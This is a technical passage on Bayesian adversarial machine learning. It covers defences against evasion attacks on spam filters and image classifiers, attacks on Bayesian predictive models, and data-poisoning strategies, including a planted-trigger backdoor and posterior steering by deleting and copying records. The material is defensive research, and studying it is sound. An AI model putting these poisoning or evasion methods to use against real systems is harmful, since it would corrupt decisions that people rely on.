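In practice, the defender draws a sample of plausible originals from $p(x\mid x')$, runs her usual classifier on each and averages the predictions. This works with any classifier that produces probabilities and any number of labels. With more than two labels, she also needs to model which errors the attacker wants, since an attacker might be satisfied if a trojan is classified as adware. Naveiro and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of splitting such a problem into a series of two-class problems, which an attacker could easily exploit.

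The distribution of originals again comes from Bayes' rule:

$$p(x\mid x')\propto p(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,p(x'\mid x,y).$$

The last factor is the forecast, $p(x'\mid x,y)$, which goes from the original input to the altered one. The 2020 preprint reverses the two inputs in one place, printing $p(x\mid x',y)$, but Gallego Alcalá's thesis has the correct order. The same group later published a version in *Statistical Science*, *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024). A defender with a discriminative classifier still needs a distribution over original inputs, $p(x)$, and can use the inputs in her training set for this.

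Like the general objective for the two-agent diagram, this average leaves out what the attack reveals about the label, so it gives wrong probabilities when attackers alter only malicious items. In the one-word filter with $q=0.7$, spammers have altered about 39% of the messages that arrive with the word. The rule gives those messages a spam probability of 0.6, the same as for clean mail without the word, although all of them are spam. The average is 0.29 for messages with the word and 0.6 for messages without it, but the correct probabilities are 0.45 and 0.31. The defender would therefore make the same decisions as the unaware filter and be right 47% of the time.

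The correction needs no new information:

$$p(y\mid x')\propto\sum_x p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,p(x'\mid x,y).$$

This version also works with discriminative classifiers and several labels. A defender can simulate the process by drawing an original input, then a label for it, then an attack, and keeping the cases that end up as $x'$. The share of each label among those cases estimates $p(y\mid x')$. The uncorrected average is less inaccurate when the original features nearly determine the label, because the attack then adds little evidence about it. This may be close to true for a classifier with many informative features, but not for a filter that uses a single word.

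### The spam experiment

Naveiro and colleagues tested their rule on the collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam. Their ordinary filter was naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the 54 words as independent once the label is known. They trained it on three quarters of the emails and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. A simulated attacker could add one word to each spam message in the test set. The defended filter used the same trained estimates as the ordinary one but summed over the possible original messages.

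Rios Insua and colleagues report the results under 0-1 utility together with the ordinary filter's results on clean mail:

| Filter | Test mail | Accuracy | Spam missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean | 0.886 | 0.190 | 0.068 (printed as 0.680) |
| Ordinary | attacked | 0.761 | 0.500 | 0.068 (printed as 0.680) |
| Defended | attacked | 0.919 | 0.177 | 0.019 |

Both papers print the ordinary filter's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate mail it flags, as 0.680, which must be a misprint. A filter that flagged 68% of legitimate mail and missed 19% of spam would classify only about 51% of this collection correctly. A rate of 0.068 gives the reported accuracies of 88% on clean mail and 76% on attacked mail. In a separate test on the same collection, Naveiro and colleagues give a rate of 0.066 for the ordinary filter.

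In that separate test, the attacker could add two words, and the data included two other collections of email. To save time, the defended filter considered only a sample of the possible originals.

| Collection | Ordinary filter | Defended filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original 4,601 emails | 0.724 | 0.904 |
| Enron-Spam | 0.534 | 0.824 |
| Ling-Spam | 0.800 | 0.958 |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message on Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. The reported error rates imply that about 75% of the Enron-Spam test mail and 83% of the Ling-Spam test mail was legitimate, so letting every message through would have been more accurate than using the ordinary filter. The defended filter was more accurate than letting everything through, by about 8 percentage points on Enron-Spam and 12 on Ling-Spam. It could still catch spam, unlike the defender with only one word to look at.

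In the one-word test, Naveiro and colleagues also tried three other utility functions. A correct label was worth 1, a missed spam message −1, and a flagged legitimate message −2, −5 or −10. Compared with a correct label, flagging legitimate mail therefore lost 1.5, 3 or 5.5 times as much utility as missing spam. As the penalty rose, the defended filter flagged less legitimate mail and missed more spam, as it should. The filter performed worse when the defender's forecast of the attacker's beliefs was more uncertain.

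### Why the defended filter beat the clean one

The defended filter had an accuracy of 0.919 on attacked mail, higher than the ordinary filter's 0.886 on clean mail. One would expect a good defence to recover some of the accuracy lost to an attack, but not to exceed the ordinary filter's accuracy on clean mail.

Naveiro and colleagues mention an explanation from earlier work on adversarial examples, that allowing for an adversary acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data too closely. Gallego Alcalá gives the same explanation for a defence that changes how the model is trained. That explanation is less convincing for the spam experiment, where the ordinary and defended filters share trained estimates and differ only in how they use them.

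Judging by the error rates, the improvement may have another cause. With the corrected false-positive rate, about 3 points of the improvement come from legitimate mail, which the attacker never touched, and only about half a point comes from spam. Naveiro and colleagues attribute the gain on legitimate mail to the defender's expectation that the spammer will alter nearly all his spam, since adding a word is so easy. When a legitimate message happens to look like typical unaltered spam, the ordinary filter flags it, but the defended filter passes it because a spammer would probably have disguised such a message. In the small example, the same reasoning lowered the probability of spam from 0.6 to 0.31 for mail without the word.

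The published simulation routine may exaggerate this effect. If it draws the attacker's traits afresh for every option, each of the dozens of one-word additions gets its own chance of a favorable draw, so the routine would underestimate the probability that he leaves the message alone.

A predictable attack can make spam easier to recognise. Suppose the good word appears in 10% of legitimate messages and in no spam, and that 40% of mail is spam, as before. On clean mail, the best filter passes everything and is right 60% of the time. If every spammer now adds the word, a defender who knows this can flag all mail that contains it. She catches all the spam and misclassifies only the 10% of legitimate messages that contain the word, so she is right 94% of the time. But if spammers stop adding the word, the same filter catches no spam and its accuracy falls to 54%.

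Running the defended filter on clean mail would help to separate the two explanations. The filter should still do well if it benefits from regularisation, but its accuracy should fall if it relies on signs of the attack. Naveiro and colleagues report no such test. In 2025, however, Arce and colleagues tested related defences on unaltered images of handwritten digits, and accuracy fell from 0.96 to between 0.87 and 0.89.

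### When the attacker differs from the forecast

In the spam experiment, the simulated attacker was almost exactly the one the defender expected. His gains, losses, costs, risk proneness and beliefs about being flagged all equalled the means of the distributions she used to model them. She also knew how many words he could add and that he would leave legitimate mail alone. Naveiro and colleagues nevertheless call him a worst-case attacker, because he knows the probability that the filter will flag his message.

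They then tested what happens when the defender misjudges the attacker. They drew the attacker's believed probability of being flagged at random around the value she assumed, using a beta distribution like the one in her own model. The defended filter always beat the ordinary one, and its accuracy stayed above 0.89 however widely the attacker's beliefs varied. Because a beta distribution might favour a defence built on one, they repeated the test by adding errors drawn uniformly from an interval around zero, and accuracy stayed above 0.87.

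The same tests compared the defender's forecast with a game-theoretic solution that assumes a single fixed value for the attacker's beliefs. When his beliefs were close to that value, the two methods performed about equally well if her distribution was narrow, but a wide distribution made her less accurate because it allowed for uncertainty that did not exist. When his beliefs were further from it, her distribution gave better results. This is good evidence for using a distribution instead of a point estimate, at least for this quantity.

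However, the tests vary only the attacker's beliefs and keep them centred on her assumption. They leave out an attacker who adds two words when she expects one, and one who does not attack at all. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), which first appeared in 2014, argues that designers should simulate a range of attacks before putting a classifier to use, since nobody can predict which ones it will meet. Each scenario should specify the attacker's goal, what he knows about the classifier, and what he can change, including what fraction of each class he alters. A test of the defended filter along these lines would vary the share of spam that attackers alter from none to all, as the table for the one-word filter does.

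It would also include an attacker who learns of the defence. Naveiro and colleagues attacked the test mail once and gave the same altered messages to both filters, so the attacker never responded to the defended filter. A spammer who learned that this filter passes messages resembling unaltered spam might stop altering his messages.

The spam experiments were initial demonstrations that a defender could turn a two-agent diagram into a working classifier. Later work has focused on how much computation this takes, since the defender has to repeat the calculation for every input she receives. Arce and colleagues note that Gallego and colleagues' way of sampling originals scales poorly with the number of features. Even a small image has too many possible originals to list. Gallego Alcalá instead simulated the attacks during training, so that the finished model can classify each new input directly.

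## Training a model against a distribution of attacks

A defender who averages over a message's possible originals can find them by simulating attacks and keeping the originals that turn into the message she received. In the one-word filter, a match takes fewer than three tries on average. With 76 binary features, exact matches are rare, so Gallego and colleagues accepted near matches on the 12 most informative features. This raised accuracy on attacked malware from 52% to 66%. With images, even near matches take too long to find.

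Sampling the original input given an attacked one, $p(x\mid x')$, is slow because it requires inverting the model of how the attacker changes inputs. A defender who simulates attacks during training avoids this step, because she only needs to sample the attacked input given the original, $p(x'\mid x)$, which she can do with the attacker model as it is.

Gallego and colleagues proposed such a method in 2020 for neural networks and other models that can be trained with gradients. Let $f_\beta(x)$ be the scores that the model gives to the labels. For each training example and a simulated alteration $x'$, training maximises

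$$\log p(y\mid x,\beta)+\log p(y\mid x',\beta)-|f_\beta(x)-f_\beta(x')|-|\log p(x\mid\beta)-\log p(x'\mid\beta)|.$$

The first two terms reward the correct label on both versions of the input, and the third penalises a difference in scores. The last term penalises the model for treating one version as more probable than the other. If both are equally probable, Bayes' rule makes $p(x\mid x')$ equal to $p(x'\mid x)$, which is the paper's argument for dropping the search for originals. This is only a heuristic, because training a network to rate two inputs as equally probable does not make them equally common. For instance, spammers who add the good word make it far more common than it was in the original mail.

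The simulated attacks reflect two kinds of uncertainty. The defender does not know exactly how the attacker will search for a good alteration, so the simulation adds noise to each step and draws the step size and number of steps at random. The attacker may not know the defender's model, so the simulation attacks several sampled values of $\beta$, or a different type of model. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network trained this way withstood two standard attacks better than a network trained with ordinary adversarial training.

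### Two graphs for one attack

*A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) starts from a full probability model instead. Its central element is the adversarial channel $p(x'\mid x,\beta)$, the defender's forecast of the attack as a distribution over altered inputs. The channel can depend on the model parameters $\beta$ ($\theta$ in the paper) because the attacker may know them. It can be random noise, a standard attack with noise added, a mixture of attacks, or a second neural network that generates alterations.

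In their graph for defence at prediction time, the label depends on the hidden clean input $x$, as it does in the two-agent diagram. The defender trains on clean data as usual and reasons back through the channel when an input arrives:

$$p(y\mid x',\mathcal T)=\frac{\mathbb E_{\beta\mid\mathcal T}\,\mathbb E_x\big[p(y\mid x,\beta)\,p(x'\mid x,\beta)\big]}{\mathbb E_{\beta\mid\mathcal T}\,\mathbb E_x\big[p(x'\mid x,\beta)\big]}.$$

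Arce and colleagues approximate the inner averages, which run over clean inputs, with a sample of training inputs. Each training input is weighted by how likely the channel is to turn it into $x'$, and the defender's prediction is the weighted average of the model's predictions for those inputs. The "online" version, unlike the "offline" one, also reweights the parameter values based on $x'$.

Both versions need the channel's density, which has a simple formula for Gaussian noise, but an attack that runs an optimisation may be available only as a simulator. Both versions are also slow. With 100 training images and five parameter samples, the online defence took about 2.5 seconds to label an image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction.

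The graph for defence in training gives every clean training input $x_i$ a fictitious altered version $x_i'$, and the label depends on that version. Read literally, this is false, since an attack leaves the true label as it was. The arrow is a device that makes the model predict each training label from inputs that an attacker might have altered. Averaging over the alterations gives

$$r_\beta(y_i\mid x_i)=\int p(y_i\mid x_i',\beta)\,p(x_i'\mid x_i,\beta)\,dx_i',\qquad p_R(\beta\mid\mathcal T)\propto p(\beta)\prod_i r_\beta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

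The paper's first version printed $p(y_i\mid x_i,\beta)$ inside the integral. The attack would then have no effect, because the channel integrates to 1. The June 2026 revision corrects the formula.

To label a new input, the defender uses the robust posterior $p_R$ in place of the ordinary one:

$$p_R(y\mid x',\mathcal T)\approx\int p(y\mid x',\beta)\,p_R(\beta\mid\mathcal T)\,d\beta.$$

She no longer needs the training data or a model of clean inputs at this stage. Like the offline defence, this rule does not use $x'$ to update $\beta$.

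### What the training objective learns

The robust posterior of a neural network is too complicated to compute exactly. Arce and colleagues use variational inference, which replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family $q_\psi(\beta)$, here one with an independent normal distribution for each weight. They choose $\psi$ to maximise

$$\tilde{\mathcal L}(\psi)=\mathbb E_{\beta\sim q_\psi}\Big[\sum_i\mathbb E_{x_i'\mid x_i,\beta}\log p(y_i\mid x_i',\beta)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi\,\|\,p\big).$$

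The first term is larger when the parameters give high probability to the correct labels of altered inputs. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much $q_\psi$ differs from the prior. Each training step draws parameters from $q_\psi$, simulates an attack on each example in a small batch, and adjusts $\psi$ to raise the objective.

$\tilde{\mathcal L}$ replaces $\log r_\beta$, the logarithm of an average in the exact objective, with an average of logarithms. The average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so $\tilde{\mathcal L}$ is a lower bound on the exact objective. It is also easier to estimate from samples.

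The substitute can be the better objective. Suppose the defender trains the one-word filter on a large amount of clean mail, with a simulated spammer who adds the word to 70% of the spam that lacks it and leaves legitimate mail alone. The average of logarithms is then highest when the filter assigns a spam probability of 0.45 to mail with the word and 0.31 to mail without it. These are the correct probabilities under attack, and summing over possible originals gives the same values. The filter learns them because the simulation turns her clean mail into a sample of the mail she will receive, and the filter fits the labels in that sample.

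Maximising $\log r_\beta$ instead gives 0.503 and 0.13. Under 0-1 utility, the defender would then flag mail with the word and be right 53% of the time, whereas she would be right 60% of the time if she passed everything. The exact objective goes wrong because a good prediction for one version of a message can offset a bad prediction for another. It also assumes that the attack does not depend on the label, but here it does, so the values of $r_\beta$ for spam and legitimate mail no longer add up to 1. Attacks that raise the model's loss on the correct label also depend on the label.

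Arce and colleagues compared $\tilde{\mathcal L}$ with tighter approximations to the exact objective on handwritten digits. With 50 simulated attacks per example, accuracy under attack was 0.83 for $\tilde{\mathcal L}$ and 0.74 for the tighter bound. With one simulated attack, $\tilde{\mathcal L}$ was slightly less accurate, at 0.67 compared with 0.71. The standard deviations were as high as 0.27, so the experiment shows little more than that the simpler objective does no obvious harm.

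The one-word calculation holds the simulated attacker fixed. If the channel depends on $\beta$, the simulated attacker reacts to every change in the model during training, and the defender then solves the sequential version of the game.

### Familiar defences as special cases

Adversarial training corresponds to a defender who is certain about both the attack and the model. Suppose the channel always applies the alteration within distance $\epsilon$ that raises the model's loss the most. If the prior is flat and the defender keeps only the most probable $\beta$, she solves the zero-sum problem of adversarial training, with $-\log p(y_i\mid x_i',\beta)$ as her loss. If she keeps the worst-case attack but averages over the parameters, she gets a method that Sabanayagam and colleagues proposed in 2025.

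Randomised smoothing comes from the graph for prediction time. A defender who uses it adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and picks the label that her classifier gives most often. To derive this rule, Arce and colleagues fix $\beta$, treat all clean inputs as equally plausible and suppose that the attacker adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The Gaussian density stays the same if $x$ and $x'$ swap places, so the hidden original has a normal distribution around the received input:

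$$p(y\mid x',\mathcal T)\approx\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal N(x',\sigma^2I)}\,p(y\mid x,\beta).$$

If the classifier outputs a single label instead of probabilities, this average is the share of votes for each label. The derivation leaves out the main attraction of randomised smoothing, a guarantee that no alteration below a certain size, deliberate or random, can change the label.

Two other defences, adversarial logit pairing and TRADES, penalise a model for giving different outputs on an input and its altered version. The third term in Gallego and colleagues' objective is a penalty of this kind. Arce and colleagues can reproduce these defences only by adding the penalty to the posterior by hand, because neither graph implies it.

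### Attacks on Bayesian models

Averaging over many parameter values can make a Bayesian model more robust, but it does not guarantee protection from attack. The University of Trieste AI Lab's *Robust and Bayesian Machine Learning* reports a proof by the lab's researchers that a fully learned Bayesian model resists gradient-based attacks in the limit of infinite data and zero training loss. The researchers also found that properly trained Bayesian models are more robust when data are finite. But small alterations can still badly fool practical networks, which have limited data and only approximate posteriors.

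A Bayesian model also gives the attacker more to aim at, because its output is a whole predictive distribution. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua set out two general attacks. One shifts the expected value of some quantity $g$ towards a target $G^*$:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\big\|\mathbb E_{y\mid x',\mathcal T}[g(x',y)]-G^*\big\|^2.$$

The other makes the predictive distribution as close as possible to a distribution $\pi_A$ that the attacker chooses, by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,p(y\mid x',\mathcal T))$. The attacker can estimate the gradients for both by sampling, so he does not need a formula for the predictive distribution.

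In one example, a winery reports slightly false chemical measurements to a rating agency, which uses a Bayesian neural network to predict the wine's quality. The winery's expected profit is about 1.4 with the true measurements, and an alteration of size 0.5 raises it to the winery's target of 3. In a separate attack on the whole distribution, an alteration of size 0.7 raises the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

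An attacker can also target the model's uncertainty. A defender may use high uncertainty to reject inputs unlike those in her training data, such as letters sent to a model trained on digits. In the same paper, alterations of size 0.5 made the model much less certain about digits, and similar attacks on letters nearly removed the difference in uncertainty between the two. Making the model less certain was easier than making it more certain. A simple linear regression suggests why, since most of the alterations moved inputs away from the training data, to regions where the model had little evidence.

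Hiding the model's architecture gave the agency almost no protection. A winery that trained a network with a different architecture on the same data did nearly as well as one that knew everything, so a defender who simulates an attacker with the wrong architecture should not expect that attacker to be much weaker. Hiding the most predictive features helped more. At size 0.5, a winery that knew only the seven most predictive of the eleven measurements missed its target by 0.43, while one that knew only the seven least predictive missed by 1.36.

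### Results on images

Arce and colleagues tested their defences on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a small Bayesian network. The main attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the model's loss and pulls it back whenever it gets too far from the original. The limit was a straight-line distance of 2, which is enough to change each of the 784 pixels by about 0.07 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

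All the trained defences in the table used a mixture of clean and altered images. Adversarial training used equal shares of each, with alterations from a single gradient step. "One step plus noise" used the same proportions but added Gaussian noise. The mixture of attacks consisted of 40% clean images with slight noise and 20% from each of three one-step attacks with different objectives. For the learned attacker, a second network generated half of the images and was trained alongside the classifier to fool it. Log loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct digit, so lower is better.

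| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 1-step attack | Accuracy, 50-step attack | Log loss, clean | Log loss, 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| One step plus noise | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned attacker | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
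| Prediction time, offline | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |
| Prediction time, online | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |

The model trained on a mixture of attacks kept its accuracy on clean images and still labelled 70% of images correctly under a much stronger attack than any it had trained on. Clean images were an essential part of the training data, because accuracy on clean digits fell to 84% when all the training images came from the noisy one-step attack and to 59% when they all came from the learned attacker.

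The online defence did best under the 50-step attack, but its probabilities were poor even on clean images. Its log loss was 3.46, worse than the 2.30 it would have scored by assigning probability 0.1 to every digit. Arce and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to too much smoothing, which blurs the differences between digits. But smoothing alone would make the predictions less confident, and a loss this high with 89% accuracy is possible only if many of the errors were very confident. Perhaps a few of the 100 training images received nearly all the weight. The poor probabilities matter to any defender whose utilities are not 0-1, because she needs accurate probabilities to choose the best label.

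The comparison with adversarial training is less convincing than it looks in the table. Adding noise to the simulated attacks apparently raised accuracy under the 50-step attack from 0.14 to 0.67. But the adversarially trained network also lost nine points on clean digits, even though half its training images were clean, so it may have trained badly. A version trained on multi-step attacks reached an accuracy of 0.95 on clean digits and 0.77 against alterations of size 1, but only 0.15 at size 2, so the use of a one-step baseline does not explain the whole gap.

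On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, adversarial training worked properly, and the gap between it and the mixture was much smaller. Adversarial training had an accuracy of 0.92 on clean images and 0.73 under projected gradient descent, compared with 0.91 and 0.79 for the mixture. With a deeper network, the mixture led by 0.53 to 0.05 under attack, but this is weak evidence in its favour because adversarial training reached only 0.41 on clean images, in a setup that Arce and colleagues call unoptimised.

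### Results on numerical predictions

For models that predict a number, Arce and colleagues used data on wine quality, the heating needs of buildings and California house prices. The table gives the root mean squared error on clean data and under the 50-step attack at size 2.

| Defence | Wine, clean | Wine, attacked | Energy, clean | Energy, attacked | California, clean | California, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
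| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Learned attacker | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Prediction time, online | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Training against a distribution of attacks worked very well on the wine and energy data, which have only 4,898 and 768 examples. It hardly helped on the California data, which has 20,640. Under this attack, the mixture had a larger error than the undefended model, while the learned attacker reduced the error by only 0.02 and had a much larger error on clean data. The defences did better against an attack that tries to raise both the model's loss and its uncertainty. That attack increased the undefended model's error to 0.76, compared with 0.63 for the mixture and 0.46 for the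 learned attacker.

None of these experiments tests a forecast of a particular attacker. Arce and colleagues chose the proportions in the mixture by hand, and the learned attacker is trained only to increase the model's error. Neither the mixture nor the learned attacker represents an attacker's costs, beliefs or reasons to prefer one mistake over another. The results support training on varied, noisy attacks, but they do not show how much a defender gains from modelling the attacker's decision problem.

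### Attacks adapted to the defence

A defence built in during training is easier to test against an attacker who knows about it than a defence applied at prediction time. For the first kind, the attacker computes the change to the input that raises the trained model's loss, averaging over the parameter samples if the model is Bayesian. For the second, the attacker also has to attack the step that weighs possible original inputs. A test that attacks only the underlying network measures protection against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

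Arce and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box but do not say whether they adapted them to each defence. The wine results give some reason to doubt that they did. The online defence had an error of 1.11 on clean data, 1.11 under the 50-step attack and 1.07 under the one-step attack. An attack aimed at the complete defence should have raised its error, unless the model's predictions hardly depend on the input, in which case the model is of little use.

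With a Gaussian channel, the online defence gives a training image more weight the closer it is to the received image. An adapted attack on the digit classifier could exploit this by moving a 3 towards the nearest training images of an 8, which would raise their weight in the average even if the underlying network still recognised the altered image as a 3. Because the defence uses a random sample of training images, the attacker would have to choose an alteration that works for most samples. Until someone runs such an attack, the online defence's accuracy of 0.81 is not directly comparable with the mixture's 0.70.

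## Learning from training data that may have been poisoned

The filters and classifiers that withstand evasion all learn from clean training data. Under a poisoning attack $a_T$, the defender receives altered data $\mathcal{T}'$ and never sees the original data $\mathcal{T}$. She has to consider which data sets the attack could have turned into $\mathcal{T}'$, and her uncertainty about them carries over into every prediction she makes.

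### Averaging over possible data sets

If the attacker only poisons, new inputs arrive unaltered. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each original data set, and the defender averages her ordinary predictions over them:

$$p(\mathcal{T}\mid\mathcal{T}')\propto p(\mathcal{T})\sum_{a_T:\,a_T(\mathcal{T})=\mathcal{T}'}p(a_T\mid\mathcal{T}),\qquad p(y\mid x,\mathcal{T}')=\sum_{\mathcal{T}}p(y\mid x,\mathcal{T})\,p(\mathcal{T}\mid\mathcal{T}').$$

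Here $p(\mathcal{T})$ is the probability she gives a data set before seeing any data. She gets it by averaging the likelihood over her prior. The sum over attacks is the probability she gives to the attacker turning $\mathcal{T}$ into $\mathcal{T}'$. She then picks the label with the highest expected utility. These formulas suit an attacker who poisons the data before he knows which message he will send.

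Suppose a bank's current fraud check catches half of all frauds. The bank tries a new check on 20 known frauds, and will adopt it if it expects the check to catch more than half of future ones. The new check catches 12. With a uniform prior on the catch rate, the posterior mean is $(12+1)/(20+2)\approx0.59$, so the bank should adopt it. Now suppose a fraudster with access to the data deletes the records of five catches. The bank sees 7 catches in 15 trials, which gives a mean of $8/17\approx0.47$, and it keeps the old check. Five is the smallest number of deletions that pushes the mean below 0.5, since deleting four leaves it at exactly 0.5.

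If the bank gives this deletion a posterior probability of $r$, the new check's expected catch rate is $0.59r+0.47(1-r)$. This exceeds the old check's 0.5 when $r$ is above $11/45$, or about 0.24. Above that threshold, the bank should adopt the new check even though its records favour the old one. The threshold is well below one half because adopting the new check when the records are genuine lowers the expected catch rate by only 0.03, while rejecting it after an attack lowers the rate by 0.09.

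The probability $r$ depends on how the bank models the fraudster. Suppose the bank knows that five of its 20 records are missing, and that either a computer fault lost them at random or the fraudster deleted five catches. If he would delete five catches whatever the results, then every count of catches from 0 to 15 in the remaining records is equally likely in both cases, so seeing those records doesn't change the bank's probability of an attack.

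A fraudster is easier to detect if he deletes records only when this changes the decision, and only as many as he needs. If he deletes exactly five catches, the original count must have been 12, so he always leaves 7 in 15. A random loss leaves that count one time in sixteen, so finding it multiplies the odds of an attack by 16. A prior suspicion of 2% is then enough to make the bank adopt the check.

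### Why poisoning is harder than evasion

The bank had only two explanations to compare, but a realistic problem has far too many to list. An attacker who deletes 20 of 152 records can choose them in about $5\times10^{24}$ ways. The defender has even more possibilities to consider when reasoning back to the original data, because the deleted records could have contained anything. By comparison, a message containing ten of a spam filter's words has only eleven possible originals if the attacker can add at most one word.

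She also has no clean sample to learn from. Against evasion, she could use her training data to estimate how common each original input was, but against poisoning she has to base $p(\mathcal{T})$ on her prior and whatever she knows from other sources. Setting aside some of the data for testing does not help if the attacker poisoned that part too, because a poisoned model may do well on a poisoned test set.

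Even a small sample that the attacker cannot reach is therefore very valuable. Suppose the bank runs ten more trials that the fraudster cannot tamper with, and the new check catches the fraud in six of them. The posterior mean is then 0.52 if the old records were genuine and 0.59 if the fraudster had deleted five catches from them, so the bank can adopt the check without deciding whether the records were genuine.

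A single poisoning attack also affects every later decision. In the one-word spam filter, a spammer could get the good word into four of the eight spam training messages. A defender who finds the word there doesn't know whether he planted it. Flagging mail without the word is right 72% of the time if he did and 56% if he didn't. Passing everything is right 60% of the time either way, so she should flag mail without the word if the probability that he planted it is above 1/4.

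Over a thousand messages, she can then expect either about 720 correct labels or about 560, depending on whether her training data was poisoned. With evasion, wrong guesses about whether individual messages were altered tend to average out over that many messages. A defender who cannot accept the worse result should require a probability above 1/4 before she starts flagging.

### Planning both attacks together

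An attacker who can both poison the data and alter his message may gain nothing from either attack alone. Suppose the one-word filter also checks for a nonsense word, which occurs in none of its sixteen training messages, and treats the two words as independent given the label. The spammer's message lacks the good word. The table gives the filter's probability that the message is spam, depending on whether he adds the nonsense word to it and whether he has planted that word in four of the eight legitimate training messages.

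| | Message unaltered | Nonsense word added |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Poisoned training data | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Adding the nonsense word has no effect on its own, because a filter trained on clean data estimates that the word is equally rare in spam and legitimate mail. Poisoning the data alone hurts the spammer, because messages without the word now look less legitimate. His message gets through only if he does both. Security researchers call this kind of attack a backdoor. The poisoned filter classifies every message without the word as it did before, so tests on ordinary mail would not reveal the attack.

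The defender also has to forecast the two attacks together. Suppose a message arrives with the nonsense word and without the good word, and she thinks that a spammer who planted the nonsense word would add it to all his spam. She should flag the message if the probability that the word was planted, given her training data, is above 0.2. If she allowed for the poisoning but forgot that the same spammer would use the word, she would flag the message only if that probability were above 0.875.

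Attackers can also use the same tools to evade a detector and to poison its training data. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, adapted programs that disguise malware to make harmless files look malicious. The altered harmless files fooled malware detectors at prediction time about as well as disguised malware did, and they did more damage when used to poison the training data.

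### Steering a posterior towards a target

A defender forecasting a poisoning attack needs to know what a capable attacker would do. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, solve the attacker's problem when the defender uses Bayesian inference and does not suspect an attack. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* contrasts this approach, which targets the posterior, with attacks on predictions.

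The attacker gives each training record $t_i$ a whole-number weight $w_i$. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone, and 2 or more adds copies. The defender's posterior becomes

$$\pi_w(\beta\mid\mathcal{T})\propto p(\beta)\prod_i p(t_i\mid\beta)^{w_i}.$$

The attacker chooses a target posterior $\pi_A$ and tries to get as close to it as he can without making so many changes that the defender notices:

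$$\min_w\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,\pi_w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i|w_i-1|\le B,\quad 0\le w_i\le L.$$

The budget $B$ limits the total number of deletions and extra copies, and $L$ limits how many times any record may appear. If the weights could be fractions, the objective would be convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. Its slope with respect to each weight is

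$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\log p(t_i\mid\beta)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[\log p(t_i\mid\beta)].$$

If the slope is positive, the record fits the current posterior better than it fits the target, so the attacker should reduce its weight; if the slope is negative, he should copy the record. In the bank's original records, with the posterior from 7 catches in 15 as the target, the slope is 0.25 for each catch and −0.26 for each miss. The fraudster can therefore delete catches or copy misses, and any five such changes bring the mean below 0.5. If he expects the bank to count its records, he can delete three catches and copy three misses, which keeps the total at 20 records, 9 of them catches, for a mean of 0.45.

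The attacker can estimate these slopes from random samples of the two posteriors, so he needs no formula for either. Carreau and colleagues' main method follows the slopes to the best fractional weights within the budget, then rounds them to whole numbers. Another method changes one record at a time and re-estimates the slopes after each change.

They tested the attack on a model of Boston house prices, to try to hide the effect of the number of rooms. With 30 changes to 404 records, the estimated effect fell from 3.2 to 0.8, while that of a house's age hardly changed. Most of the deleted records were expensive houses with many rooms or cheap houses with few. The attack picked similar records when the defender used a different prior, so an attacker with enough data may not need to know the defender's prior.

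A second test used a trial in Mexico that offered microcredit to a random selection of 16,560 businesses. The original data suggested no reliable effect on profit, with a posterior mean of −4.71. After 20 deletions and copies, the mean was 6.28, with a 95% credible interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker would probably have concluded that microcredit works. The attack also changed the estimated noise level a lot, which suggests that it relied on a few businesses with extreme profits. The model assumes normally distributed errors, which gives such businesses great influence.

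Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday (2026) later allowed the attacker to alter recorded values instead of deleting or copying whole records. Similar calculations can guide attacks on neural networks. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues estimated how small edits to training data would change a trained network. On CIFAR-10, editing 0.2% of the data could work about as well as inserting explicit poison examples.

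### Steering a single decision

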